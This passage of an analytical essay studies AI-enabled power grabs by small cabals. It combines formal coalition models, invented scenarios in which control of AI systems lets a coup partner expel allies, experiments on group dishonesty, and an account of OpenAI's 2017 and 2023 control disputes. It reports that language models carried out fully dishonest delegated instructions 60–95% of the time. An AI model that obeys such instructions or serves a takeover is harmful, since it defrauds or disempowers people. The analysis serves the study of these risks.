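| Chile, 1973–1990 | Four commanders | Yes | Disputed: Barros says yes, but many earlier scholars say no |
| Argentina, 1976–1983 | Three commanders | Yes | Yes |
| Libya, 1969–2011 | A group of young officers | Yes | Until about 1975 |

Only the second column answers Kastner's question, but none of the three definitions requires a researcher to fill it in. Older data sets also give each regime a single label for its whole duration. Libya was a junta for about six years and a personal dictatorship for more than thirty, so either label would be wrong for some of those years.

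Suppose, using invented numbers, that groups carry out 80 of every 100 seizures of power and individuals carry out 20. In half of the groups, one member soon takes over, so 60 regimes end up with one ruler and 40 are still ruled by a group. If regimes with one ruler last 15 years on average and group regimes last eight, about 74% of the regimes in existence at any given time will have one ruler. Someone looking at those regimes might conclude that individuals who seize power alone are the main danger, although they carried out only a fifth of the seizures.

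The example's least arbitrary assumption is how long regimes last, because Geddes and colleagues report that military regimes don't last as long as other kinds of autocracy. The share of groups that fall under one member's control is much less certain. If it were a tenth instead of half, one-man regimes would make up only about 42% of the total at any given time.

### What a better record would contain

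Settling the question would take a data set of attempts to seize power, including those that failed, because comparing the success rates of groups and individuals requires both successes and failures. Timoneda and colleagues already use a list of coup attempts, about half of which failed. For each attempt, a researcher would need to establish who planned it, when each person joined, what share of power each expected and who was indispensable to the plot. The researcher would record separately the people who helped without knowing the aim and the plots that the authorities stopped early, although many of those plots will never come to light.

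The record would then have to follow the winners year by year. It would show who could block a decision, who controlled promotions in the armed forces, what happened to each founder and whether anyone took his seat. With enough cases, researchers could estimate how often a group's victory turns into one person's rule and how long this takes. They could also test whether seats that belong to an institution, as in Chile and Argentina, make the change less likely.

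The list of planners would be the hardest column to fill, because a ruler who has pushed his partners aside has a strong reason to exaggerate his own part. Pinochet later wrote that he had been preparing the army to act since 1972. By most other accounts, Merino and Leigh were committed to the coup before he was, and he agreed to join them on 9 September 1973, two days before it took place.

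## A model of which small coalitions hold together

Tullock's claim that a junta shrinks to one man doesn't explain why its members would go along with this. Someone who helps expel a colleague gets a larger share of power, but he may be the next to go from the smaller group that remains. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) built a formal model around this risk to identify which groups can last when only their members' own interests hold them together.

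In the model, each person has a fixed quantity of power, which the three economists compare to guns. A group's power is the sum of its members' power. Any subgroup with more than half that total can expel everyone else, and those expelled have no further say. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Members cannot make binding promises. A person with 10 units of power cannot commit to sharing equally with a partner who has 1, because nobody could make him keep his word after they had won.

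### How to find the ruling coalition

A subgroup is winning if it has more than half the power of the group it belongs to. A group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both winning and self-enforcing. Because this definition refers to itself, it is applied to the smallest groups first. One person alone is always self-enforcing, and from there one can work out which pairs are, then which groups of three, and so on.

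Write γ(X) for the total power of a group X, and φ(X) for the coalition that ends up ruling if X is the starting point. The rule is:

1. If X is one person, φ(X) = X.
2. Otherwise, list every smaller group Z within X for which γ(Z) > γ(X)/2 and φ(Z) = Z.
3. If the list is empty, the whole group stays together and φ(X) = X. If not, φ(X) is the group on the list with the least total power.

The last step follows from self-interest. Every group on the list has more than half of the power, so any two groups must have members in common. Those members get a larger share in the group with less total power, and the other group cannot win without them.

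Suppose Anna has 3 units of power and Boris has 4. Boris has more than half of the 7 units, so he expels Anna and rules alone. The same thing happens in any pair whose members are not exactly equal.

Now add Clara, who has 5 units. The total is 12, so no one has more than half alone, but any two together do. If Anna and Boris expelled Clara, Anna's share would rise from 25% to 43%, but Boris, who is stronger, would then expel her, so she refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

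A fourth member, David, has 6 units, which brings the total to 18. Any three of the four now have more than half. Every group of three is also self-enforcing, because no member outweighs the other two combined. Anna, Boris and Clara form the group of three with the least total power, so they expel David, the strongest. Anna can safely agree because the remaining group will keep her.

Sometimes a coalition expels its weakest member rather than its strongest. In another of the economists' examples, four people have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The only self-enforcing threesome is 4, 7 and 10, because in each of the others one person has more power than the other two combined. Those three therefore expel the person with a power of 2.

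If Anna, Boris and Clara keep their powers of 3, 4 and 5, what happens to David depends on his own power in a surprising way. The table leaves out exact ties, which the model mostly assumes do not occur.

| David's power | Who rules | David's share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Anna, Boris and Clara | None |
| Between 1 and 5 | Anna, Boris and David | 13% to 42% |
| Between 5 and 12 | Anna, Boris and Clara | None |
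| Above 12 | David | Everything |

With 6 units, David would do better to give some up. With 4.5, he would replace Clara in the ruling coalition and receive 39% of the spoils. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people may likewise give up guns to convince potential partners that they will not overpower them later.

### Why groups of near-equals last only at certain sizes

A group lasts only if no smaller group within it that could itself last holds more than half of the full group's power. When members have nearly equal power, whether the group lasts depends on how many members it has.

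| Size of group | Largest smaller group that could last | Does it have more than half the power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes, if it is the slightly stronger person | One rules |
| 3 | 1 | No | All three stay |
| 4 to 6 | 3 | Yes | Three remain |
| 7 | 3 | No | All seven stay |
| 8 to 14 | 7 | Yes | Seven remain |
| 15 | 7 | No | All fifteen stay |

Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ᵏ − 1 for any whole number k. Six people can split into two groups of three, and the slightly stronger three can then expel the others. With seven people, any three make up less than half.

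Groups of other sizes can last if their members have very unequal power. For example, four people with powers of 1, 2, 4 and 6.5 would stay together, because in any three of them, one person has more power than the other two combined, so the weaker two would not be safe.

Under majority rule, adding or removing one member always makes a self-enforcing group unstable. If Kastner's chief executive recruited the security chief and the head of alignment, the three could last as a group if they were nearly equal in power. But if one of them died or went to prison, the stronger of the other two would take over, so each would have a selfish reason to keep both partners safe. The rule assumes that nobody new can join, so it fits less well with juntas that replace lost members. Chile's four commanders removed one member, as the model would predict for four near-equals, but then replaced him.

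### Patience and the claim that juntas shrink

In a short follow-up, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2008), the three economists test Tullock's claim by letting the struggle continue for an unlimited number of periods. Members receive their shares in every period and care less about later periods than about the present one. If they are patient enough, there is at most one round of expulsions, and the remaining coalition lasts. If they care very little about the future, the group shrinks to one person, as Tullock thought.

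Anna's choice depends on how much she values future power. Let δ be the value she puts on a share of power in the next period, relative to the same share now. If she stays with Boris and Clara, she gets 25% in every period, which is worth 0.25/(1 − δ) to her. If she helps Boris expel Clara, she gets 43% for one period and nothing after that. Staying is better if 0.25/(1 − δ) > 0.43, so δ must be above about 0.42. If Anna cared less about the future than this, she would help Boris, who would then expel her and become dictator, even though Clara had more power at the start.

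Danger can have the same effect as impatience. If Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that the whole regime will fall before the next period, she should value that period at no more than 40% of the present one, and she will take what she can get now. But the model has no outside enemies, so it leaves out one reason to stay together, which is that expelling Clara could make the regime more likely to fall.

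The result also depends on a small penalty each time the coalition changes. Without it, more than one outcome may be possible. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider only strategies that depend on who is in the coalition now, not on how it formed. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, point out that such models cannot account for the effects of history. For instance, Boris can't earn a reputation for loyalty, and nobody trusts him less after he betrays a partner. Some pairs might last if reputations matter.

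Expulsion must also be final. The follow-up compares a junta with a legislature, where members outside the governing coalition keep their votes. In the legislature, Anna and Boris can safely govern without Clara. If Boris later tried to remove Anna, Clara would vote with Anna against him, because she dislikes the disruption and gains nothing from it. The ruling coalition can therefore be larger in a dictatorship than in a democracy. A conspirator who kept loyal troops after being expelled might protect the weaker of the two who remained, much as Clara does in the legislature.

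### When one partner controls the AI

Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss AI, so this example and its numbers are invented. Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara have seized control with 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and only Clara can give orders to the AI systems. As the systems improve, her power rises from 5 to 8 while her partners' power stays the same. She now has more than half of the 15 units and can rule alone. This is one way to understand Forethought's point that a coup leader could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI.

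The change would be sudden even if the AI improved gradually. While Clara's power rises from 5 to just under 7, Anna and Boris together still outweigh her and the group holds together. Once her power passes 7, she outweighs them both and they can do nothing to stop her.

If they see this coming, the group may break up first, because a member who is expected to become very powerful is in danger while her partners can still act. Anna had been protecting Clara because she feared being left alone with Boris. But if Clara will expel her next year anyway, Anna has no future share to protect. Joining Boris to expel Clara would give Anna 43% this year, compared with 25% if all three stay. Clara could invite her to expel Boris instead, but that would give Anna only 37.5%. So Anna and Boris expel Clara before her AI systems improve, and Boris then expels Anna.

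The same fear could stop the plot at the start. Anna and Boris would risk a coup for a share of power, but they may refuse to join if they expect to lose that share as soon as Clara's AI systems improve. Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) centres on this problem of whether supporters can trust a new leader. If the coup needs all three, a refusal by either Anna or Boris prevents it. So AI that can replace allies makes a cabal harder to form as long as the plot still needs allies. It offers no such protection if Clara can act alone, or if her helpers are unwitting and never ask for a share.

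Instead of refusing, Anna and Boris could demand access to the AI systems before the coup. If access adds 3 units to each person's power, they have 6, 7 and 8, and Clara cannot outweigh the other two. The access need not even be equal. If it adds *a* units to Clara's power, *b* to Anna's and *c* to Boris's, the three stay together as long as

5 + *a* < 7 + *b* + *c*,

so Clara's gain must be less than 2 units more than her partners' gains combined. She may be glad to agree, just as David gained by giving up guns, because she would rather have a share of a successful coup than no coup at all.

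In the model, a promise of access after the coup would be worthless unless the AI systems could enforce it. Even access granted before the coup has to be hard to take back, which is another reason for Clara's partners to want their own AI systems.

### An experiment with a partner who is too strong

Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, tested whether people avoid a partner who could dominate them later. Four players competed for a sum of money. One, the strong player, had the most votes but fewer than half. He could form a majority with any one of the three weak players, or the three weak players could form one without him.

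In one version of the game, players agreed on a coalition and on how to split the money at the same time, and the agreement was binding. In another, they formed the coalition first and divided the money afterwards, and the split needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. Suppose each weak player has 2 votes. A strong player with 3 votes who forms a coalition with one weak player has 60% of its votes, so he needs his partner's agreement. If he has 5 votes, he has 71% and can take all the money.

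The extra votes made no significant difference to the strong player's chance of being in the winning coalition when agreements were binding. When the money was divided later, they made him significantly less likely to be in it, and he earned less on average. Letting players say in advance how they meant to divide the money did not solve this problem for a strong player who had too many votes.

This supports the idea that Anna and Boris would want more than Clara's word. But the weak players had an easy alternative, since they could win the prize without the strong player. Potential conspirators often have no such option. If the coup depends on Clara's AI systems, her partners have to choose between a risky alliance with her and no coup. Some people might accept the risk, especially if they doubted that she would get rid of them.

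### Power that nobody can measure

The model gives clear results because everyone in it knows exactly how much power the others have. In a real cabal, this would be much harder to know. The head of alignment in Kastner's scenario may have almost no power or nearly all of it, depending on whom Agent-4 obeys, and his partners cannot check. A coalition's power also may not be the sum of its members' power. One person might hold the password to an AI system and another might control the electricity supply to its data centre, and neither could do much without the other.

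A group of three could be less stable when nobody knows who is strongest than when everyone does. Anna refuses to join Boris because she knows that he would beat her. Suppose instead that she thinks she has a chance *q* of beating him and taking everything. Counting only her final share, she should help to expel Clara if *q* is above 25%, which is what she gets if the three stay together. Boris should join her if his own chance is above 33%. So both will want to expel Clara if *q* is between 25% and 67%. Each would want better odds if the loser is likely to be killed.

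Exact equality causes a similar problem. If all three have 5 units, neither member of a pair can expel the other, so any two can safely expel the third and raise their shares from 33% to 50%. Small differences in power make pairs dangerous for their weaker members. If access to AI became the only source of power that mattered, partners who had demanded equal access for protection might find that it made them easier to expel.

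### When expulsion is costly or difficult

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the remaining members lose very little from each expulsion. That may be wrong for a junta whose members command armies. If only Boris and Anna were left, Boris would get 57% of the spoils. If fighting her would destroy more than 43% of what they have, he does better to let her stay, and the pair can last. AI could make the assumption more realistic. Removing a partner whose only power comes from an account on somebody else's system may take a few seconds, so the model might fit an automated regime better than the juntas it was designed to explain.

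Raising the share of power needed to expel people doesn't always protect them. Suppose defenders have an advantage, so that it takes 60% of a group's power to expel the rest. Clara has only 56% of the power in a pair with Boris, so she can no longer expel him. Boris can therefore safely join her in expelling Anna, since the two of them have 75% of the power in the original group. The higher threshold has reduced a stable group of three to two. At 80%, no pair could expel the third member, so all three would stay.

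Evidence from actual dictatorships supports the model's general conclusion better than its exact predictions. Egorov and Sonin, two of the economists who built the model, cite research finding that many nondemocratic regimes are a balance between factions that cannot defeat one another, so rule by one person is not inevitable. But this evidence does not show that near-equal groups of four become groups of three, or that groups of seven last longer than groups of six.

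The model also holds each member's power fixed, so a coalition that is self-enforcing today can still be short-lived. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a sudden advance in AI gives one of three partners more power than the other two combined. The chance of this happening within ten years is 65%. Anna might still have good reason to stay each year until then, because a 90% chance of keeping her share for another year is well above the 42% she needs.

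## Experiments on cheating and collusion: are groups more willing than individuals?

The earlier count of willing insiders was based on the assumption that people are no more willing to break the law with a partner than alone. If having a partner makes them more willing, cabals will be more common than that count suggests. Researchers can't run experiments on treason, but psychologists and economists have often measured how readily people lie for money, both alone and together.

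### Lying in pairs

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had students in Germany play a dice game in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a result. The second player saw that number, rolled another die in private and reported a result. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 to each. If they differed, neither earned anything. The game lasted 20 rounds, one of which counted for payment.

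Honest pairs would report a match in one round out of six (16.7%), but the 20 pairs reported one in 81.5% of rounds. Another 36 students each played both roles and reported matches in 55% of rounds. Some of the reported matches were real. If nobody concealed a real match, the second players in pairs claimed a false one in about 78% of the rounds without a match, compared with about 46% for students playing alone.

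The pairs also made less effort to look honest. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, compared with 19% of the students who played alone. A partner's example seemed to matter, since all five second players whose partner always reported a six claimed a match every time, compared with five of the other 15. When Weisel and Shalvi repeated the paired game in Britain, they found similar amounts of lying, and doubling the payments made no difference.

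### Lying in threes, with time to talk

*I Lie?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2016), a working paper later published in *Management Science* (2018), studied 273 people in Munich. Each participant watched a video of a die roll and was asked to type in the number. A five paid the most and a six paid nothing. The experimenters knew which video each person had seen, so they could tell who lied.

Everyone first reported alone, and between 31% and 41% lied, depending on the treatment. In the next part, 39 people reported alone again, and 61.5% of them lied. The others joined groups of three in which everyone had seen the same video. They could chat anonymously for up to five minutes before each typed in a number. In half of the groups, members earned money only if all three entered the same number, and 89.7% of these members lied. In the other half, each member's pay depended only on their own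 entry, but 86.3% lied.

Even groups made up of people who had been honest at first mostly lied after the chat. Some of these people had first seen a five, so they'd had no reason to lie and their honesty proved little. Only 13 groups had three members who had all passed up a chance to gain by lying. In these groups, 83% of members lied when the three had to agree, and 67% lied when they did not have to.

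### A wider set of studies

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. It put every result on a scale where 0% means honest reports and 100% means the most profitable lie possible. The average was about 36%, so groups lied a good deal but passed up most of the extra money they could have gained by lying.

The pooled data contain only groups, so they cannot show whether groups lie more than individuals. They suggest, however, that the first dice experiment found an unusually high rate of reported matches. In 32 treatments where both partners earned the same from the dice game, second players reported matches 52% of the time, compared with 81.5% in that experiment. This is slightly below the 55% that Weisel and Shalvi found for students playing alone, although the comparison is rough because the 32 treatments used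 different people, stakes and instructions.

*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023) criticises a different meta-analysis of lying for averaging experiments too different for the average to mean much, and the same worry applies here. Comparisons within one experiment, where the same researchers assigned similar people to act alone or together, are better evidence that acting together makes a difference, and both experiments above found that it did.

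The pooled data are more useful on how dishonesty spreads. When the first player reported a six every time, 68% of second players claimed a match every time, compared with 26% when the first player did not. Partners also lied more as the rounds went on. The choice of partner may matter too. In one study in the pool, which first sorted people by whether they tended to follow rules, pairs of rule followers scored about 16% on the dishonesty scale and pairs of rule breakers about 41%.

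### Loyalty, argument and shared blame

Weisel and Shalvi tested loyalty to a partner by paying some second players €1 a round whatever they reported. These players gained nothing from a match but still reported one 41.5% of the time, which implies that they lied at about 30% of their opportunities. People lied more when only they would gain (46%) and most when both would gain (78%). But loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because the Munich groups lied about as much when one member's lie earned the others nothing.

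The Munich chat records suggest that groups lied more because members argued for lying. They did so in 40 of the 78 groups, and argued for honesty in only 19. To check whether people had just needed time to find excuses, Kocher and colleagues gave another 39 participants five minutes to write down their thoughts alone. About 67% of them lied, which is not significantly more than the 61.5% who lied without this step.

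Talking also changed people's beliefs about how others behave. Before and after the task, participants guessed how many people in an earlier experiment had claimed the top payment. Their guesses rose by more than 30 percentage points if they had been in a group, and by 13 points if they had worked alone. Group members seem to have learned from one another that the rule against lying was weaker than they had thought.

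There is less support for shared blame, the idea that each member feels responsible for only part of the wrong. In the Munich experiment, members each typed in their own number and the experimenters could see it, so being in a group didn't hide what anyone reported, though members may still have felt less guilty. If sharing blame reduces each member's guilt, larger groups should also lie more. Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between groups of two and three, but one extra person may be too small a change to show an effect.

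### Why cooperation gets harder with more partners

People who agree to break a rule together must still keep to their agreement when each could gain by breaking it. Economists study this problem with experimental markets in which participants act as firms. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Together, the firms earn the most if they all limit production, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others keep the price up.

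Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, compared markets with two to five firms. The table shows their results alongside the temptation to cheat in a textbook market, where demand is linear and all firms have the same constant cost per unit. If *n* firms share the most profitable total output equally, a firm that breaks the agreement earns (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*) times its agreed profit in that period. The third column shows how much a firm must value the next period's profit, relative to the present one's, to keep the agreement if a single breach would end cooperation permanently.

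| Firms | Extra profit from one breach | Patience needed | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.53 | Some collusion |
| 3 | 33% | 0.57 | Output near the level where each firm looks after itself |
| 4 | 56% | 0.61 | No collusion |

The patience needed to sustain cooperation rises only slightly from two firms to four, so temptation alone may not explain why cooperation disappeared. Four people who can't talk probably also find it harder to all start showing the same restraint at the same time.

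More time helps pairs of firms collude, but it doesn't seem to help groups of four. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) found in *From Imitation to Collusion* that markets that were very competitive after 50 periods had begun to turn collusive after 100. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods and saw the same change with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

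Conspirators can talk to each other, unlike the participants in most of these markets. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later studies in which smaller markets colluded more, but in some of them the result comes only from games without communication. In Munich, all 39 groups that needed to enter the same number did so after the chat, whereas three people deciding separately would have agreed only about a fifth of the time.

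Together, the two kinds of experiment suggest that cheating and collusion are most likely in groups of two, or of three if the members can talk to each other. The cheating studies give no reason to expect more cheating in groups of two than in groups of three, and they provide little evidence about larger groups, since only one study in the pool used groups of six. The market experiments suggest that groups of four are less likely to collude. The limit on group size may be tighter for a plot than for a cartel, because one informer can send everyone to prison, while a firm that produces too much only reduces its partners' profits.

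In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a group of three holds together better after a coup than a group of two. So although a pair may be the easiest group to hold together while plotting, it could be one of the hardest to hold together once in power.

### Handing the task to a machine

A lone plotter has no partner to share the guilt or supply arguments, but he may be able to give the dishonest work to an AI system. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In some of the studies, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, and the researchers varied how participants made the report.

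About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only chose a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% chose full honesty. People who would not report a false number, or tell a machine to report one, were often willing to ask for profit without saying how the machine should get it.

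This resembles the position of Kastner's executive, who can order his AI systems to protect the company from the government without saying how. Leaders can also distance themselves from wrongdoing by leaving the details to human subordinates. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe how Volkswagen's top managers chose to ignore the method that made the company's cars appear less polluting. In research by Köbis and colleagues, people who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not consistently ask for more cheating from machines than from human agents. Vague instructions seem to provide this distance whether they are given to a machine or a person.

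Machines and people differed much more in how they responded. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions roughly 25% to 40% of the time, while the language models did so roughly 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Warning the models against the specific kind of cheating made them comply less often but usually did not stop them entirely. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

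The gap grows when a scheme needs several agents. If it needs five and each complies independently 40% of the time, all five will comply about 1% of the time, compared with about 77% if each complies 95% of the time. But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. If one copy agrees, the others probably will too, so a plotter can learn a lot by asking just one. He can't learn much about five colleagues by asking one of them, and each colleague who refuses is also a witness.

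An AI delegate therefore gives one person some of the moral distance that a group gives, but perhaps not the reassurance. People in the Munich groups changed their minds about how others behave, and a user learns nothing about that from a machine that only obeys. A chatbot that argued for cheating might provide more of that reassurance. Testing this would require an experiment in which similar people face the same temptation alone, with a partner, when delegating to a silent machine, and with a machine that argues for lying.

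### From dice to treason

In the earlier example, 20 insiders each had a 5% chance of being willing to take part in a coup, which gave a 26% chance that at least two were willing. Suppose instead that 5% would start a plot but more would join one if a colleague asked. In the first dice experiment, having a partner raised lying from 46% to 78%. If an invitation raised willingness to join a coup in the same proportion, about 8.5% would join. The chance that a pair could form would rise to 46%, as long as nobody reported the person asking. A pair would then need only 1.4 times a lone plotter's chance of success to pose the same risk as a lone plotter, down from 2.4 times.

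The effect is larger if we scale the odds instead of the probability. The odds of lying were about four times as high in pairs, and the same increase would raise 5% to about 18%. The chance of a pair would then be 62%, and pairs would need almost no advantage. An AI delegate would affect the share of people who would start a plot, which is 5% here. If it doubled that share to 10%, the chance of at least one willing insider would rise from 64% to 88%.

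These figures probably exaggerate the effect of acting in a group, because the experiments lacked most of what holds people back from a coup. Leib and colleagues included only tasks in which nobody punished lying, whereas even members of an ordinary cartel risk prosecution. Most of the lies also took money only from the experimenters. Groups scored about 17 points lower on the dishonesty scale when a lie took money from other participants or a charity, after allowing for other differences between the studies. Their average score was 13% in studies outside the laboratory and 47% in laboratory studies.

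It is unclear whether much higher stakes would make groups more or less willing to cheat. In games where partners reported one after the other, each extra dollar that a group could gain by lying was associated with a score 1.3 points higher. But we can't extrapolate from a maximum of about $35 to control of a country, where the prize and the punishment would both be enormous.

Discussion might also discourage people from breaking a rule they take seriously. The Munich participants were discussing a few euros from a research budget, and they mostly found reasons to take the money. Kocher and colleagues leave open whether groups would talk themselves into behaving well where the norm is stronger. Most people object much more strongly to overthrowing their government than to misreporting a die roll, so a plotter who raises the idea with two colleagues may hear better arguments against it than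 he had thought of himself. In Munich, people lied less in groups where somebody argued for honesty, although those groups may have been more reluctant to lie from the start.

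## OpenAI, 2017 to 2023: founders, directors and staff contest control

The people in the cheating experiments had little at stake and answered to nobody outside the group. The founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued in 2017 over who would control it, and in 2023 its directors dismissed the chief executive and took him back within five days. These disputes give some evidence of how many people must agree before control of a leading AI company changes hands. Nobody has accused anyone involved of plotting a coup against a state. The 2017 dispute was a business negotiation, and the directors had a legal right to dismiss their chief executive.

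### Four founders and one majority

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They were already worried about who would control advanced AI. In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In November he proposed requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

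By the summer of 2017, the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and a for-profit company to raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published many of their messages from that autumn while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to choose messages that helped its case. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the new company. Musk also wanted to be its chief executive.

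In an email on 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three more seats. This would give him control at first, but he expected that to "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. With 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with.

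However, his plan also required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new director, so on a board of seven, two votes could block any candidate. If Musk's four appointees voted as he wished, he could keep his majority for as long as he liked. The other founders could block his candidates too, but that would only have left his majority in place.

On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email from himself and Brockman, titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever and Brockman feared he would keep it. He had insisted on becoming chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated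 the job.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and they thought it was a bad idea to choose a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he wanted to, when another structure could prevent it. Anna and Boris had similar reasons to distrust Clara's promises in the coalition example.

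Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. But they credited him with resisting Musk when they were ready to ignore the question of long-term control. They admitted they had been thinking about what their shares might be worth in two or three years. OpenAI says the founders came close to accepting Musk's terms.

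Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. He left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the control of the non-profit's board, and Altman became chief executive. Two or three reluctant people had been enough to stop Musk from gaining control, but only because they refused before he had it.

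### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three directors from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on security and technology. A majority of directors could remove any other director without warning. Three other directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four.

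Sutskever had been waiting for a change like this. In sworn evidence for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo to the three outside directors in a disappearing email, but not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

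| Date | What the directors did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Dismissed Altman, removed him and Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive | Brockman and three senior researchers resigned |
| Saturday 18 November | Discussed Altman's return, and a merger with the rival company Anthropic around the same time | Executives and investors pressed for his return |
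| Sunday 19 November | Appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, in place of Murati | Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices |
| Monday 20 November | Sutskever apologised and signed a staff letter against the board | Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and 745 of 770 employees threatened to leave |
| Tuesday 21 November | Agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board | Altman accepted an investigation and gave up his seat on the board for the time being |

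The investors could not outvote the directors, because the non-profit controlled the company. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, tried to get Altman reinstated, as did the investment firms Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dispute put the sale at risk.

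Microsoft's offer gave employees another place to work. Suppose an employee deciding whether to sign the letter faces the same losses as the hesitant officer in the earlier example, 9 for joining the losing side and 2 for doing nothing. If a job at Microsoft reduces the loss from joining the losing side to 3, she will sign if she thinks Altman has more than a 33% chance of returning. Without the job offer, she would need to think his chance was above 78%.

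The four directors also agreed on little beyond the dismissal. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposed merger with Anthropic, but he remembered the other three, especially Toner, as much more supportive. At one point weeks earlier, he had supported removing Toner from the board after she published an article that he recalled as praising Anthropic. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner said something to the effect that this could be consistent with its mission, and Sutskever disagreed. The merger talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

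Murati also stopped siding with the directors. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Yet as interim chief executive she worked to bring Altman back. Without her support, the directors could still use her evidence but could not easily run the company.

Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes. Once he and Brockman were off the board, three of the remaining four were enough, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could lawfully have kept Shear in charge even after Sutskever changed sides. But if everyone who signed the letter had left, OpenAI would have had only 25 employees left.

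Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". He also told the court, according to Reuters, that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's employees. The directors had prepared a case against Altman, but they seem to have given much less thought to who would obey them afterwards, which plotters against a state usually try to work out.

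### What the review and the trial settled

D'Angelo stayed on the new board, and the other three left. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, but not a full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

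More evidence came out in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. McCauley said in recorded testimony that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had also heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account of the calls was second-hand, as was much of Sutskever's memo. He admitted in his deposition that he had not checked several of Murati's claims with the people they concerned.

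Altman seems to have been unsure that he would win. Fortune (2026) quotes a message in which he asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad."

Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He lost on 18 May. An advisory jury of nine found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict form shows that the jury did not decide the allegations themselves, and Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). The trial produced useful testimony about 2017 and 2023 but no ruling on whose account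 was right.

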